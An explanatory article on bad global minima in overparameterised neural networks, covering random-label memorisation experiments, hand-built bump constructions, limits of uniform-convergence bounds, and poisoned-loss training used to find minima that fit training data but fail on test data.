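# Bad global minima in deep networks: why they exist and why gradient descent rarely reaches them

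## What is a bad global minimum?

A bad global minimum of a neural network is a setting of its weights that fits the training data perfectly but does far worse on new data than the solutions ordinary training finds. The term comes from *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas, 2019). Large networks have many such settings, but gradient descent rarely ends at one, and researchers still disagree about why.

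A network's weights are its adjustable numbers. The architecture fixes how the units connect, and the weights determine which output each input produces. For example, in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a small version of the Inception architecture, with 1,649,402 weights, to classify images from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes. They used 50,000 of the photographs for training and the other 10,000 for testing.

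For each photograph the network produces ten scores, one per class. A loss function turns the scores and the correct label into a single number, which is small when the correct class scores well above the others. The training loss is the average over the $n$ training examples:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $w$ stands for all the weights, $f_w(x_i)$ for the network's output on example $x_i$, and $y_i$ for the correct label. Training error is the share of training examples the network gets wrong. Test error is the share it gets wrong among examples not used in training, and a network generalises well if its test error is low.

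Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) starts from random weights. At each step it takes a small random batch of training examples, computes the gradient (the direction in weight space in which the loss on that batch rises fastest) and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. The small Inception network has about 33 weights for every training photograph, so it is overparameterised, meaning it has enough weights to fit its training set in many different ways. Zhang and colleagues trained it without explicit regularisation such as weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, or data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images. The trained network classified all of the training photographs and 85.75 percent of the test photographs correctly.

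Researchers often picture the training loss as a landscape, where each setting of the weights is a location and the loss is its height. Training is then like a ball rolling downhill. A global minimum is a point with the lowest loss in the whole landscape, while a local minimum is at least as low as the points near it. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example with two weights and the loss $(vw-1)^2$. The loss is zero wherever $vw = 1$, so the global minima form two curves rather than a single point.

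The landscape picture can mislead when a network has more than a million weights. Sun and colleagues describe a two-dimensional slice through three trained solutions of a 164-layer network. Each solution seems to sit in its own hollow in that slice, but a curved path of almost constant loss joins two of them outside it. The picture also leaves out test error, and two points with the same training loss can generalise very differently. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) treats it as well known that a network's loss often has infinitely many minima, only some of which generalise well.

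### Bad local minima and bad global minima

An older worry was bad local minima, where training gets stuck while the training error is still high. Soudry and Carmon (2016) use "bad" in this sense in *No bad local minima*, and prove that overparameterisation removes much of the risk. Their main theorem covers networks with one hidden layer, a single output and squared-error loss. If the first layer has at least as many weights as training examples, then for almost every dataset, all local minima at which the loss is differentiable have zero training error.

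The proof works by counting equations. At a local minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight is zero, and each of these conditions is a linear equation in the network's errors on its $n$ training examples. If $n$ of the equations are independent, every error must be zero. To show independence, which is the hard part, Soudry and Carmon multiply the units' outputs by a little random noise.

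*Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Poczós and colleagues, 2018) studies networks with two layers of weights and ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. It proves that gradient descent from a random start reaches zero training loss if the hidden layer is wide enough and no two inputs are parallel. The proof follows the weights through training and shows that, in a network this wide, each unit's weights stay close to their starting values, where the loss behaves almost like a simple bowl. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) extends the result to deep networks much wider than those used in practice.

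*Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (2019) constructs bad local minima in networks of any depth and width. Width does change their shape and frequency. Sun and colleagues report a theorem that if the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples, bad local minima can form only flat plateaus, never the floor of an enclosed basin. For CIFAR-10, that would take 50,000 units, far more than practical classifiers have. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape* (2023) needs less width and concludes that bad local minima occupy only a small fraction of the weight space. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) points out that exceptions remain even in applied work. Large image classifiers, though, routinely reach zero training error.

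None of this concerns test error, and the 2018 paper on deep networks lists low test loss among its open problems. A bad global minimum has zero training error but high test error. Detecting it requires testing the network on new examples, because the high test error doesn't show up in the training loss or its gradient.

Brutzkus, Globerson and colleagues (2017) studied both bad local minima and bad global minima in *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data*. With ReLU units, SGD very probably gets stuck in a local minimum when the network is small and reaches a global one when it is large. With leaky ReLU units, which let a fraction of each negative input through, every point of zero gradient is a global minimum, so there are no bad local minima. A large enough network still has global minima that overfit, but Brutzkus and colleagues proved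 that SGD finds one that generalises if a flat boundary can separate the two classes and the training set is large enough.

### The random-label experiment

Much of the interest in bad global minima goes back to a simple test by Zhang and colleagues. They gave every photograph in the CIFAR-10 training set a label drawn at random from the ten classes. The labels stayed fixed during training, so a ship labeled "frog" kept that label in every epoch. Everything else, including the architecture and the learning-rate schedule, stayed the same. Since the labels no longer had anything to do with the images, nothing the network learned from them could help on the test set.

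The small Inception network fitted the random labels perfectly. Its accuracy on the test photographs was 9.78 percent, about what guessing among ten classes gives. Fitting the noise took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true labels. Other architectures behaved in much the same way, as these results without explicit regularisation show:

| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
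|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (an older convolutional design) | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the images with random pixels, and the networks fitted those too. When they randomised only some of the labels, the network still fitted the whole training set, but its test error rose steadily towards 90 percent as the share of random labels grew. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a full-sized Inception network reached 95.20 percent training accuracy on random labels. With the true labels and no explicit regularisation, the same architecture classified 59.80 percent of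 the test images correctly, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing.

A network that can memorise noise could presumably memorise its true labels in an equally useless way, yet after ordinary training it generalises. Classical learning theory did little to explain this. One of its standard tools, Rademacher complexity, measures how closely a class of models can match random labels of plus or minus one. A class that can match any such labelling scores the maximum of 1, which makes the resulting bound on test error too loose to exclude anything. More generally, the architecture and the algorithm were the same in both runs, so they alone cannot explain why test error was 14 percent with true labels and 90 percent with random ones. Explicit regularisation does not explain the difference either, since weight decay and random cropping raised the small Inception network's test accuracy by only about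 three points, to 89.05 percent.

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) also concludes that we may learn nothing about generalisation from a proof that training reaches zero loss, because training also reaches zero loss on random labels.

The network that fitted random labels is not a bad global minimum for the true task. About nine in ten of its training labels were false, so its training error on the true labels is very high. The experiment establishes that the network has the capacity to fit random labels. Liu and colleagues later used weights of this kind as a starting point for training on the true labels.

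Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, objects that the result did not require a new theory. A Gaussian process, a much older statistical model, can also fit CIFAR-10 with partly randomised labels and still generalise respectably. A high-degree polynomial shows the same pattern if it has a mild penalty on its higher-order terms. Wilson argues that a model needs only enough flexibility to fit anything and a soft preference for simple solutions among those that fit, and that error bounds accounting for this preference are decades old. Zhang and colleagues had maintained their position in a 2021 extended version of their paper. Wilson's objection is a strong one against the claim that neural networks are unique, but it doesn't explain where a network's preference comes from, since nobody writes one into the training loss. The preference might come from an implicit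 bias of SGD, a tendency to pick some perfect fits over others, or from the network itself.

### What counts as bad, and what counts as a minimum

A global minimum is bad if its test error is much higher than ordinary training achieves with the same architecture on the same data. This baseline is fairly stable because, as Liu and colleagues observe, SGD runs from different random starts tend to generalise about equally well. For the small Inception network without explicit regularisation, the baseline is a test error of about 14 percent, so a perfect fit to the training data with a test error of 48 percent would be a bad global minimum. The fully connected network with three hidden layers also has a test error of about 48 percent, but its minimum is not bad in this sense because ordinary training of that architecture does no better. There is no sharp threshold, but a difference of two or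 three points, which weight decay or cropping can make, is too small to count.

In *Do highly over-parameterized neural networks generalize since bad solutions are rare?*, Martinetz and Martinetz (2022) instead call a global minimum bad if its true error exceeds a fixed number $\varepsilon$. This definition suits a theorem about the fraction of global minima that are bad, but it doesn't distinguish high error due to a weak architecture from high error due to a poor choice among the solutions that architecture allows.

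In a small example from Liu and colleagues, a network with 100 units in each hidden layer learns to separate two well-spaced clouds of 50 points each. SGD finds a boundary that classifies all 100 points correctly whether it starts from random weights or from weights first trained to fit random labels. The boundary from the random start keeps nearly the greatest possible distance from both clouds, while the other is contorted and has only a small margin.

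The term "global minimum" also needs a qualification, because cross-entropy loss has no lowest point at any finite setting of the weights if the network can classify every training example correctly. Most classifiers train with this loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. With two classes, the loss on one example is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the lead of the correct class's score over the other. A lead of 5 gives a loss of about 0.0067 and a lead of 10 about 0.000045, but no finite lead gives zero. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, doubling the weights of its last layer doubles every lead, which lowers the loss without changing any of the network's answers.

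Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) studied the simplest case, a linear classifier on data that a flat boundary can separate, in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. They proved that after $t$ steps of gradient descent the loss shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/t$, while the weights grow without limit, roughly as $\log t$. Strictly speaking, then, a classifier trained with cross-entropy has no global minimum. In the literature on bad minima, "global minimum" means a setting of the weights with zero training error or a training loss very close to zero, also called an interpolating solution. Squared-error loss avoids this difficulty, because a network that reproduces its targets exactly has a loss of exactly zero.

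### Which networks the evidence covers

Most of the experiments use image classifiers trained for many epochs, until they fit their data perfectly. Liu and colleagues, for example, trained on CIFAR for 350 epochs. Large language models are usually trained under different conditions, and Xiao (2024) compares the two in *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning*. When a standard image network trains on CIFAR-10, its training and test errors fall together at first, then separate as the network fits every training image. When a language model trains on a large collection of web text, its training and test losses stay together to the end, even after Xiao increases model size 500-fold and computation 250,000-fold. The model never comes close to fitting all of its text, so the distinction between good and bad perfect fits doesn't apply to it.

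A rough calculation shows how far Xiao's models were from a perfect fit. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Xiao trained most of his models on 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so they could store only about 0.2 bits per token. His 151-million-parameter models finished with a loss of about 4.3 bits per token.

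The contrast has softened as developers run short of new text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes repeating pretraining data as already widespread, and finds that larger models overfit repeated data faster. Still, only a little repetition is useful. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that with a fixed amount of text, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. Training for more epochs raises the loss on unseen text, and this overfitting does not require the model to fit its training data perfectly.

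Fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a language model on a smaller set of chosen examples, looks more like the image experiments. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-R1's developers went through their curated examples two or three times and that Llama 3's developers used "multiple epochs". Findings about bad global minima probably apply more readily to fine-tuning than to pretraining, though two or three passes may still leave the model well short of a perfect fit.

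## Why must such solutions exist?

Bad global minima exist because a training set fixes a network's outputs at only a finite number of inputs. The same thing happens in a linear model, which multiplies each number in the input by a weight and adds the results. Suppose the model has three weights and two training inputs, $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,0,1)$, both with target 1. The weights $(1,0,0)$ fit both examples exactly. So do $(-9,10,10)$, because $-9+10=1$. But on the new input $(1,0,0)$, the first set of weights gives 1 and the second gives $-9$.

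The weights $(1,0,0)$ and $(-9,10,10)$ differ by a multiple of $(1,-1,-1)$, which gives zero on both training inputs. Adding any multiple of it leaves the training predictions unchanged, so the weights $(1+t,\,-t,\,-t)$ fit perfectly for every $t$. On the new input they predict $1+t$, which can be any number. Gradient descent from zero weights ends much closer to $(1,0,0)$ than to $(-9,10,10)$, although both have zero training loss.

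Every linear model with more weights than training examples has directions like this one. Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio (2017), in *Generalization in Deep Learning*, prove that if the training inputs are also linearly independent, the model can fit any set of targets. If the training and test inputs are all linearly independent of one another, the same reasoning shows that some choice of weights is right on every training example and wrong on every test example.

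The other half of their theorem shows that large weights alone don't make a solution bad. If some direction gives zero on both the training and test inputs, there are arbitrarily large weights, arbitrarily far from the true ones, that still predict well on both. For instance, suppose we add a fourth number to each input that always equals the first. The weights $(1001,0,0,-1000)$ then make the same predictions as $(1,0,0,0)$, despite being much larger.

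### Right on the training set, wrong elsewhere

A similar argument works for networks, with relabelling in place of linear algebra. Suppose a network can fit any labels on $n+m$ examples. If we give $n$ training examples their true labels and $m$ test examples wrong ones, some setting of the weights fits all these labels. That setting has zero training error but gets every test example wrong.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment with partly randomised labels comes close to demonstrating that such solutions exist. If a fifth of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels are random, a network that fits them all is right on the other 40,000 photographs and wrong on about nine in ten of the 10,000 with random labels. If we count only the 40,000 as training data, this network fits its training data perfectly and fails on most of 10,000 other photographs. But relabelling determines the network's answers only on the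 relabelled photographs, and its error on new photographs is well below 90 percent.

A stronger construction produces a network that fails on nearly all possible inputs. It starts with a network $g$ that is wrong almost everywhere. Such a network is easy to make from a good one by rewiring the last layer so that each class's score appears under another class's name. Doing this to the small Inception network would make all its correct answers wrong, for a test error of at least 85.75 percent. The next step is to correct $g$ at the training points and nowhere else.

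Choose a direction $u$ in the space of inputs along which the training points all have different positions $t_i = u \cdot x_i$. Almost any direction will do if no two training inputs are identical. Then build a narrow bump around each position from three ReLU units:

$$b_i(x) = \frac{1}{h}\Big[\mathrm{ReLU}(u\cdot x - t_i + h) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u\cdot x - t_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(u\cdot x - t_i - h)\Big]$$

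The bump equals 1 at the training point, falls in a straight line to zero at a distance $h$ on either side, and stays at zero beyond that. If $h$ is smaller than the smallest gap between positions, no bump affects any other training point. The combined network is

$$f(x) = g(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(y_i - g(x_i)\big)\, b_i(x)$$

At each training input, the correction replaces $g$'s output with $y_i$, so $f$ fits the training set exactly. This takes $3n$ hidden units on top of those in $g$. If $g$ is deep, some extra units in each later layer carry the bumps to the output.

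Away from the training points, $f$ and $g$ differ only in thin slabs perpendicular to $u$. If the probability density of $u \cdot x$ never exceeds $p$, a new input falls in a slab with probability at most $2nhp$. The test errors of $f$ and $g$ therefore differ by at most this amount, which shrinks to zero as the bumps narrow.

Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correct label is always 1, and the sign of the output gives the predicted class. Let $g$ output $-1$ everywhere, and place training points at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. With $h = 0.01$, nine units make $f$ positive only within 0.005 of each training point, so the test error is 97 percent. With $h = 0.001$ it is 99.7 percent, but the output weight on the middle unit of each bump goes from $-400$ to $-4{,}000$. The slopes grow as $1/h$, although a ReLU unit can split a slope between its incoming and outgoing weights, so that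 each grows only as $1/\sqrt{h}$. Every smaller value of $h$ gives another bad global minimum, so there are infinitely many.

### How large must the network be?

For CIFAR-10, the bumps would take 150,000 units. Theorems on memorisation show that much smaller networks can fit arbitrary labels on $N$ points. Each theorem gives bad minima if we set $N = n + m$, keep the correct labels on the $n$ training points, and assign wrong labels to the other $m$.

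The simplest constructions use one hidden layer with one unit per point. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers*, reduce this to two layers of about $2\sqrt{N}$ units each, for any set of $N$ distinct inputs and a single output. They choose the weights so that each point activates its own pattern of units, with each unit used for many points. They also prove that a network with two hidden layers can't do this with substantially fewer units. For classification they add a third layer, and hidden layers of about 2,000, 2,000 and 4,000 units are then enough to memorize a million images in 1,000 classes.

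For all 60,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, their theorem requires hidden layers of 492, 492 and 40 units, or about 1.8 million weights, which is roughly the size of the fully connected network with three hidden layers that Zhang and colleagues trained. If no two photographs are identical, some setting of such a network's weights therefore classifies all 50,000 training photographs correctly and all 10,000 test photographs incorrectly.

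A network can even memorise $N$ points with fewer than $N$ weights. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, build one only 12 units wide but about $\sqrt{N}$ layers deep. It projects the inputs onto a line and divides them into about $\sqrt{N}$ groups. For each group, two very long numbers among the weights encode the positions and labels of its members in binary. Later layers extract a few digits at a time until they find the position that matches the input, then output the label stored with it.

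The points must keep a minimum distance from one another, and each weight needs about $\sqrt{N}$ bits. Vardi and colleagues also prove that weights this long are unavoidable. $N$ arbitrary yes-or-no labels contain $N$ bits of information, so $\sqrt{N}$ weights need about $\sqrt{N}$ bits each to store them.

| Construction | Hidden layers | Hidden units | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 | $N$ | $2N + d$, with one projection direction shared by all units |
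| Yun and colleagues | 2 | about $4\sqrt{N}$ | about $4N + (2d+6)\sqrt{N}$ |
| Vardi and colleagues | about $\sqrt{N}$ | about $\sqrt{N}$ | about $\sqrt{N} + d$, each with about $\sqrt{N}$ bits |

Here $d$ is the number of values in each input, the network has a single output, and the last row leaves out constant and logarithmic factors.

Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, cover networks between the wide and deep designs. For inputs that aren't extremely close together, memorisation is possible when width squared times depth squared is about $N$, again up to logarithmic factors. Halving the width thus requires roughly twice the depth. If some points are exponentially close, this size is no longer enough, and the number of weights has to grow in proportion to $N$.

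All of these results are for fully connected networks with hand-chosen weights. The random-label experiment is more direct evidence that the convolutional networks people train in practice have the same capacity.

### Fitting noise without harm

The bump construction also works on top of a good network. Suppose $g$ is correct everywhere, but some of the training labels are wrong. Adding a bump at each mislabelled point fits every training label and changes the network's output only in the slabs around those points. In the example with three training points, let $g$ output 1 everywhere and flip the label at 0.5 to $-1$. One bump of half-width 0.01 fits the flipped label and raises the test error from zero to 1 percent.

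This network has the same kind of spikes as the bad one and equally large weights. Both fit their training labels perfectly. The bad one fails because of the network to which the spikes are added, which determines the answer on nearly every new input.

Something similar can happen without deliberate spikes. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, study linear regression with a few useful input features and a huge number of junk features, each very weak and unrelated to the target. The targets contain random noise, and the paper considers the weights with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) that fit them exactly. The junk parts of different examples are almost perpendicular in high dimensions, so the model can store the noise from each training example in its own direction. The junk part of a new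 example is nearly perpendicular to all of these directions, so it picks up almost none of the stored noise. As the training set grows, the error on new data approaches the lowest possible value.

In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) use localised spikes in a proof about networks whose weights are drawn at random from all those that fit the data. They attach the spikes to a small, correct network to show that a compact fit to the corrupted labels exists. They don't expect a randomly drawn network to contain such spikes, and their bound on its error grows with the share of corrupted labels. Noise also raised the test error of trained networks in Zhang and colleagues' experiments with partly random labels. So it is possible to fit noise harmlessly, but a network that fits noise may do it in a more damaging way.

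### Guarantees that cover every perfect fit

Bad minima limit what uniform convergence, the main tool of classical learning theory, can guarantee. A uniform convergence bound limits the gap between training error and test error for all models in a class at once. If the class contains a network with zero training error and 97 percent test error, the bound must be at least 97 percent. Such a bound is called vacuous because it excludes almost nothing. Any guarantee that covers every interpolating solution of a network with bad global minima has this problem.

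According to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a class of models has the uniform convergence property exactly when its capacity is finite. A network of fixed size can have finite capacity, but the resulting bound becomes useful only once there are far more training examples than the network can memorise. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) calls uniform convergence bounds vacuous at practical scale, including those based on the size of the weights rather than their number.

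Learning theory doesn't contradict the fact that large networks can generalise. Kawaguchi and colleagues point out that the theory proves low capacity leads to a small gap, but high capacity doesn't have to lead to a large one. Practitioners can also detect a bad minimum without such a theory, by testing the model on held-out examples. By Kawaguchi and colleagues' formula, if a billion candidate models are fixed in advance and compared on 10,000 held-out examples, there is a 90 percent chance that none has a true error more than 6.94 percentage points above its held-out error. This protects a practitioner from choosing a bad model, but doesn't explain why training produced one that generalises.

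Even shrinking the class to the solutions that SGD finds does not always solve the problem, as Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) prove in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. Their simplest example is a linear classifier for two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$. Each input has a few signal coordinates, which determine the class, and many more coordinates of Gaussian noise. Training starts with the weights at zero and adds each training input multiplied by its label.

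The signal contributes 4 towards the correct class on every input. The noise contributes almost nothing on a new input, but about 32 towards the correct class on a training input, because the weights contain a copy of that same noise. If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training input, the signal still contributes 4 towards the correct class, but the noise now contributes about 32 towards the wrong one, so the classifier misclassifies every reversed input.

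The reversed dataset is as likely as the original, because Gaussian noise is symmetric. A uniform convergence bound may leave out a small fraction of unusual datasets, but it must leave out the same ones for every classifier, so some dataset and its reversal both remain. The classifier learned from the original has a test error of at most a tiny $\varepsilon$ but misclassifies every point in the reversal. The bound must therefore be at least $1-\varepsilon$, even though every classifier in the class generalises well.

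Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network with 100,000 ReLU units. They trained it to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. Test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. But when they moved each training point to the nearest place on the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all the moved points. They conjecture that SGD generally finds solutions that are simple on a large scale but have tiny irregularities around the training data.

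In another experiment, which used MNIST's handwritten digits and trained on one example at a time, several published generalization bounds rose as the training set grew, while test error fell. This problem was less severe with larger batches.

In both examples the method of proof fails, but the learned classifiers do well on fresh data, so none of this means that SGD finds bad minima. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) adds that this failure doesn't conflict with the theorem that learnability requires uniform convergence, since a general requirement needn't explain why one algorithm succeeds on one data distribution.

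The proof is also limited to two-sided bounds, which restrict the difference between training and test error in either direction, as Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge. Zhou and colleagues reply that a classifier with low test error and high error on some other dataset is not a worrying failure. They prove that two-sided bounds fail in their own regression problem too, but that uniform convergence works if it covers only models with both zero training error and a small norm. Neither condition is enough by itself. In the three-weight example, the good fit $(1,0,0)$ has a norm of 1 and the bad fit $(-9,10,10)$ has a norm of about 16.8.

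Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, make uniform convergence usable by applying it to a substitute for the trained model. In noisy linear regression, the substitute is the minimum-norm fit to the training data with the noise removed from the targets. Uniform convergence bounds the substitute's gap between training and test error. A separate calculation, based on how the trained model fits the noise, bounds how much that model differs from the substitute.

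Another way out is to give different solutions different guarantees. Wilson favours bounds that assign each model $h$ a prior weight $P(h)$ before seeing the data. For errors between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\text{test error}(h) \;\le\; \text{training error}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

Here "test error" means the expected error on new data. Suppose a model with a description of $k$ bits gets a weight of $2^{-k}$. With 50,000 training examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound guarantees a gap between training and test error of at most 10 percentage points only if the description is no longer than about 1,440 bits. The bound reaches 100 percentage points at about 144,000 bits, or fewer than three bits per bump in a network with 50,000 bumps. Bump networks can therefore exist without invalidating the guarantee for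 simpler networks.

Bounds of this family can be informative for real networks. Wilson cites one showing that a model with millions of weights has a CIFAR-10 test error of at most 16.6 percent. But they don't work everywhere. Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayes bounds, a related type, are nearly vacuous in their examples. The approach also requires the trained network to have a short description.

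### Existence and training

Proving that bad minima exist does not show how common they are or whether training reaches them. Yun and colleagues prove that if SGD starts within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of an interpolating solution where the loss is differentiable, it quickly reaches a point that has a loss of order $\varepsilon^4$ and lies within $2\varepsilon$ of that solution. The result also applies to solutions with high test error, so training that starts near a bad minimum can also end near it.

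The constructions don't show how often ordinary training, which starts from random weights, leads to a bad minimum. Even an infinite family of bad solutions can fill a negligible share of the weight space, and Madhow and Wang give conditions under which good fits occupy far more of it than bad ones.

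## How can a modified loss force training into a bad minimum?

Bump networks have hand-chosen weights, but gradient descent can also produce a bad global minimum if the loss rewards wrong answers on extra examples. Huang, Emam and colleagues used this method in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) to look for bad minima near the path of ordinary training. They had first trained two models of similar size on CIFAR-10: a ResNet-18, which is a convolutional network with shortcut connections between layers, and a linear model that used pixel values and products of pairs of pixels. Both fitted the training photographs, but the ResNet classified 92 percent of the test photographs correctly and the linear model only 49 percent. Perhaps the ResNet did better because its bad minima were rare and far from any random starting point.

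### The poisoned loss

To check, Huang and colleagues took extra examples from the same source as the training set and trained a network to get them wrong. They call these examples poison, a term from research on attackers who slip harmful examples into training data. The poisoned loss is

$$L_{\text{poisoned}}(w) = \frac{1-\beta}{|D_t|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_t} -\log p_w(x,y) \;+\; \frac{\beta}{|D_p|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p} -\log\big[1-p_w(x,y)\big]$$

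Here $D_t$ is the training set, $D_p$ is the poison set, and $p_w(x,y)$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class $y$ of input $x$. The poison factor $\beta$ is the share of each batch that comes from the poison set, so $\beta = 0$ gives ordinary training.

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss. The second is a reversed version, which is close to zero when the correct class gets almost no probability and grows without limit as that probability approaches 1. Suppose $\beta = 0.5$ and the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on every training example. If it does equally well on the poison examples, the poisoned loss is about 2.31. If it gives their correct classes a probability of only 0.01, the poisoned loss is about 0.01, so this loss penalises networks that generalise well.

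A network that drives both terms to zero also minimizes the original loss. Neither term can be negative, so the original training loss is at most $L_{\text{poisoned}}/(1-\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.5$, a poisoned loss of 0.01 means a training loss of at most 0.02. A misclassified training example has a loss of at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, because its correct class has a probability of at most one half. Once the average training loss falls below $0.69/n$, the network must classify all $n$ training examples correctly.

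The reversed logarithm term cannot fall below zero. If we instead subtracted the ordinary cross-entropy on the poison set, the total loss would have no lower limit, and an optimiser could keep reducing it by making the network ever more wrong about a single poison example, even at the expense of the training examples. The derivative of the reversed term with respect to the correct class's score is $p_w(x,y)$, so a poison example has almost no further influence once the network is confidently wrong about it.

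With two classes, the reversed term is exactly the cross-entropy for the opposite label, but with ten classes it does not determine which of the nine wrong answers the network gives.

### Results on spirals and house numbers

The first test was the swiss roll, a task with two classes of points arranged in spirals. An ordinary SGD run reached perfect training accuracy and 98.5 percent test accuracy. Huang and colleagues saved the weights every ten epochs during this run and started poisoned training from each saved point. Every time, even when the network had nearly finished learning the task, they found a minimum with near-perfect training accuracy but test accuracy below 53 percent, where guessing gives 50.

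They also drew the boundary between the two classes for a good and a bad solution of a six-layer network. The good solution's boundary stays well away from the training points. In the bad solution, many training points sit on small islands of their own class surrounded by the other, or at the tips of narrow peninsulas, which resembles the bump construction.

The second test used SVHN, a set of photographs of house-number digits. The dataset includes 531,000 "extra" images besides the roughly 73,000 training images, and Huang and colleagues took the poison from these extra images. They trained a ResNet-18 with and without poison, using the same initial weights and otherwise identical settings. Both runs reached 100 percent training accuracy. Test accuracy was 97.1 percent without poison and 28.2 percent with it.

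The SVHN result goes further than the relabelling argument, because the network got most test images wrong even though they were in neither the training set nor the poison set. Its accuracy was still well above the 10 percent expected from guessing, probably because some test images resemble the training images more than the poison images.

Raising the poison factor on the swiss roll produced networks with steadily worse test accuracy, though all had more than 99.5 percent training accuracy.

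### Adding wrongly labelled data

An earlier method simply adds examples with wrong labels. Wu, Zhu and E (2017), in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, wanted to compare good and bad minima, but found bad ones hard to obtain from the training set alone because random starts always led to good ones. They therefore minimised

$$\frac{1}{|S_{\text{train}}|}\sum_{x \in S_{\text{train}}} \ell\big(f_w(x),\,y\big) \;+\; \gamma\,\frac{1}{|S_{\text{attack}}|}\sum_{x \in S_{\text{attack}}} \ell\big(f_w(x),\,y_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

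where $S_{\text{attack}}$ is a set of "attacking" data with deliberately wrong labels and $\gamma$ is the weight of the attack. In a small example, they fitted networks to five noisy points from a cubic curve. After ordinary training, even a 12-layer network with about 18,000 weights gave a simple curve. With attacking data, they obtained a much more complicated curve through the same five points.

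For images, they trained a convolutional network with only 3,781 weights on the first 512 training images of MNIST or SVHN, and drew the attack set from the remaining training images. A network this small presumably can't memorise tens of thousands of wrong labels, but it only has to fit the 512 correct ones to reach a bad minimum. They also trained a ResNet-32 with about half a million weights on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, and used the other 40,000 as the attack set. By varying $\gamma$ and the size of the attack set, they obtained solutions with about 100 percent training accuracy but very different test accuracies, some no better than random guessing.

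*Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) describes a similar method. It combines 10,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 photographs with a "confusion set" of randomly labelled ones, and varies the size of the confusion set to produce minima of different quality. Random labels do slightly less damage than wrong ones, since about one in ten is correct by chance.

The lowest test accuracies come from a more extreme version. Merkulov and Oseledets (2019), in *Empirical study of extreme overfitting points of neural networks*, gave the test images wrong labels, copied them until they were about as numerous as the training images, and trained on both sets together. Fully connected networks, small convolutional networks and ResNets all reached nearly 100 percent accuracy on the training set and nearly zero on the test set. Adding a penalty on large weights did not prevent this. But the networks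 had memorised wrong answers to the test images, so their near-zero accuracy is poor evidence of how they would do on new images, and the 28.2 percent on SVHN is more informative.

### A toy example with 16 points

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) used a poisoned loss to train networks to fit 11 training examples and fail on five test examples, a problem small enough to plot. The networks had 2, 4, 10, 15 and 20 hidden units. The example illustrates how increasing network size allows bad minima that ordinary SGD training does not reveal.

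One hidden unit per point is enough to memorise any labels, so the 20-unit network is certain to have the required bad minimum if it has a single hidden layer. Whether the narrower networks have it depends on where the points lie.

In a talk on the same work, Chiang and colleagues gave a larger example, a convolutional network with over 10,000 weights that sorts images into two classes. It can fit its training set of at most 32 images while misclassifying 10,000 test images. As in the bump construction, such a network can be a good one with its classes swapped. It then only has to memorise the exceptions, which are the training images and the few test images that the swapped network would otherwise get right.

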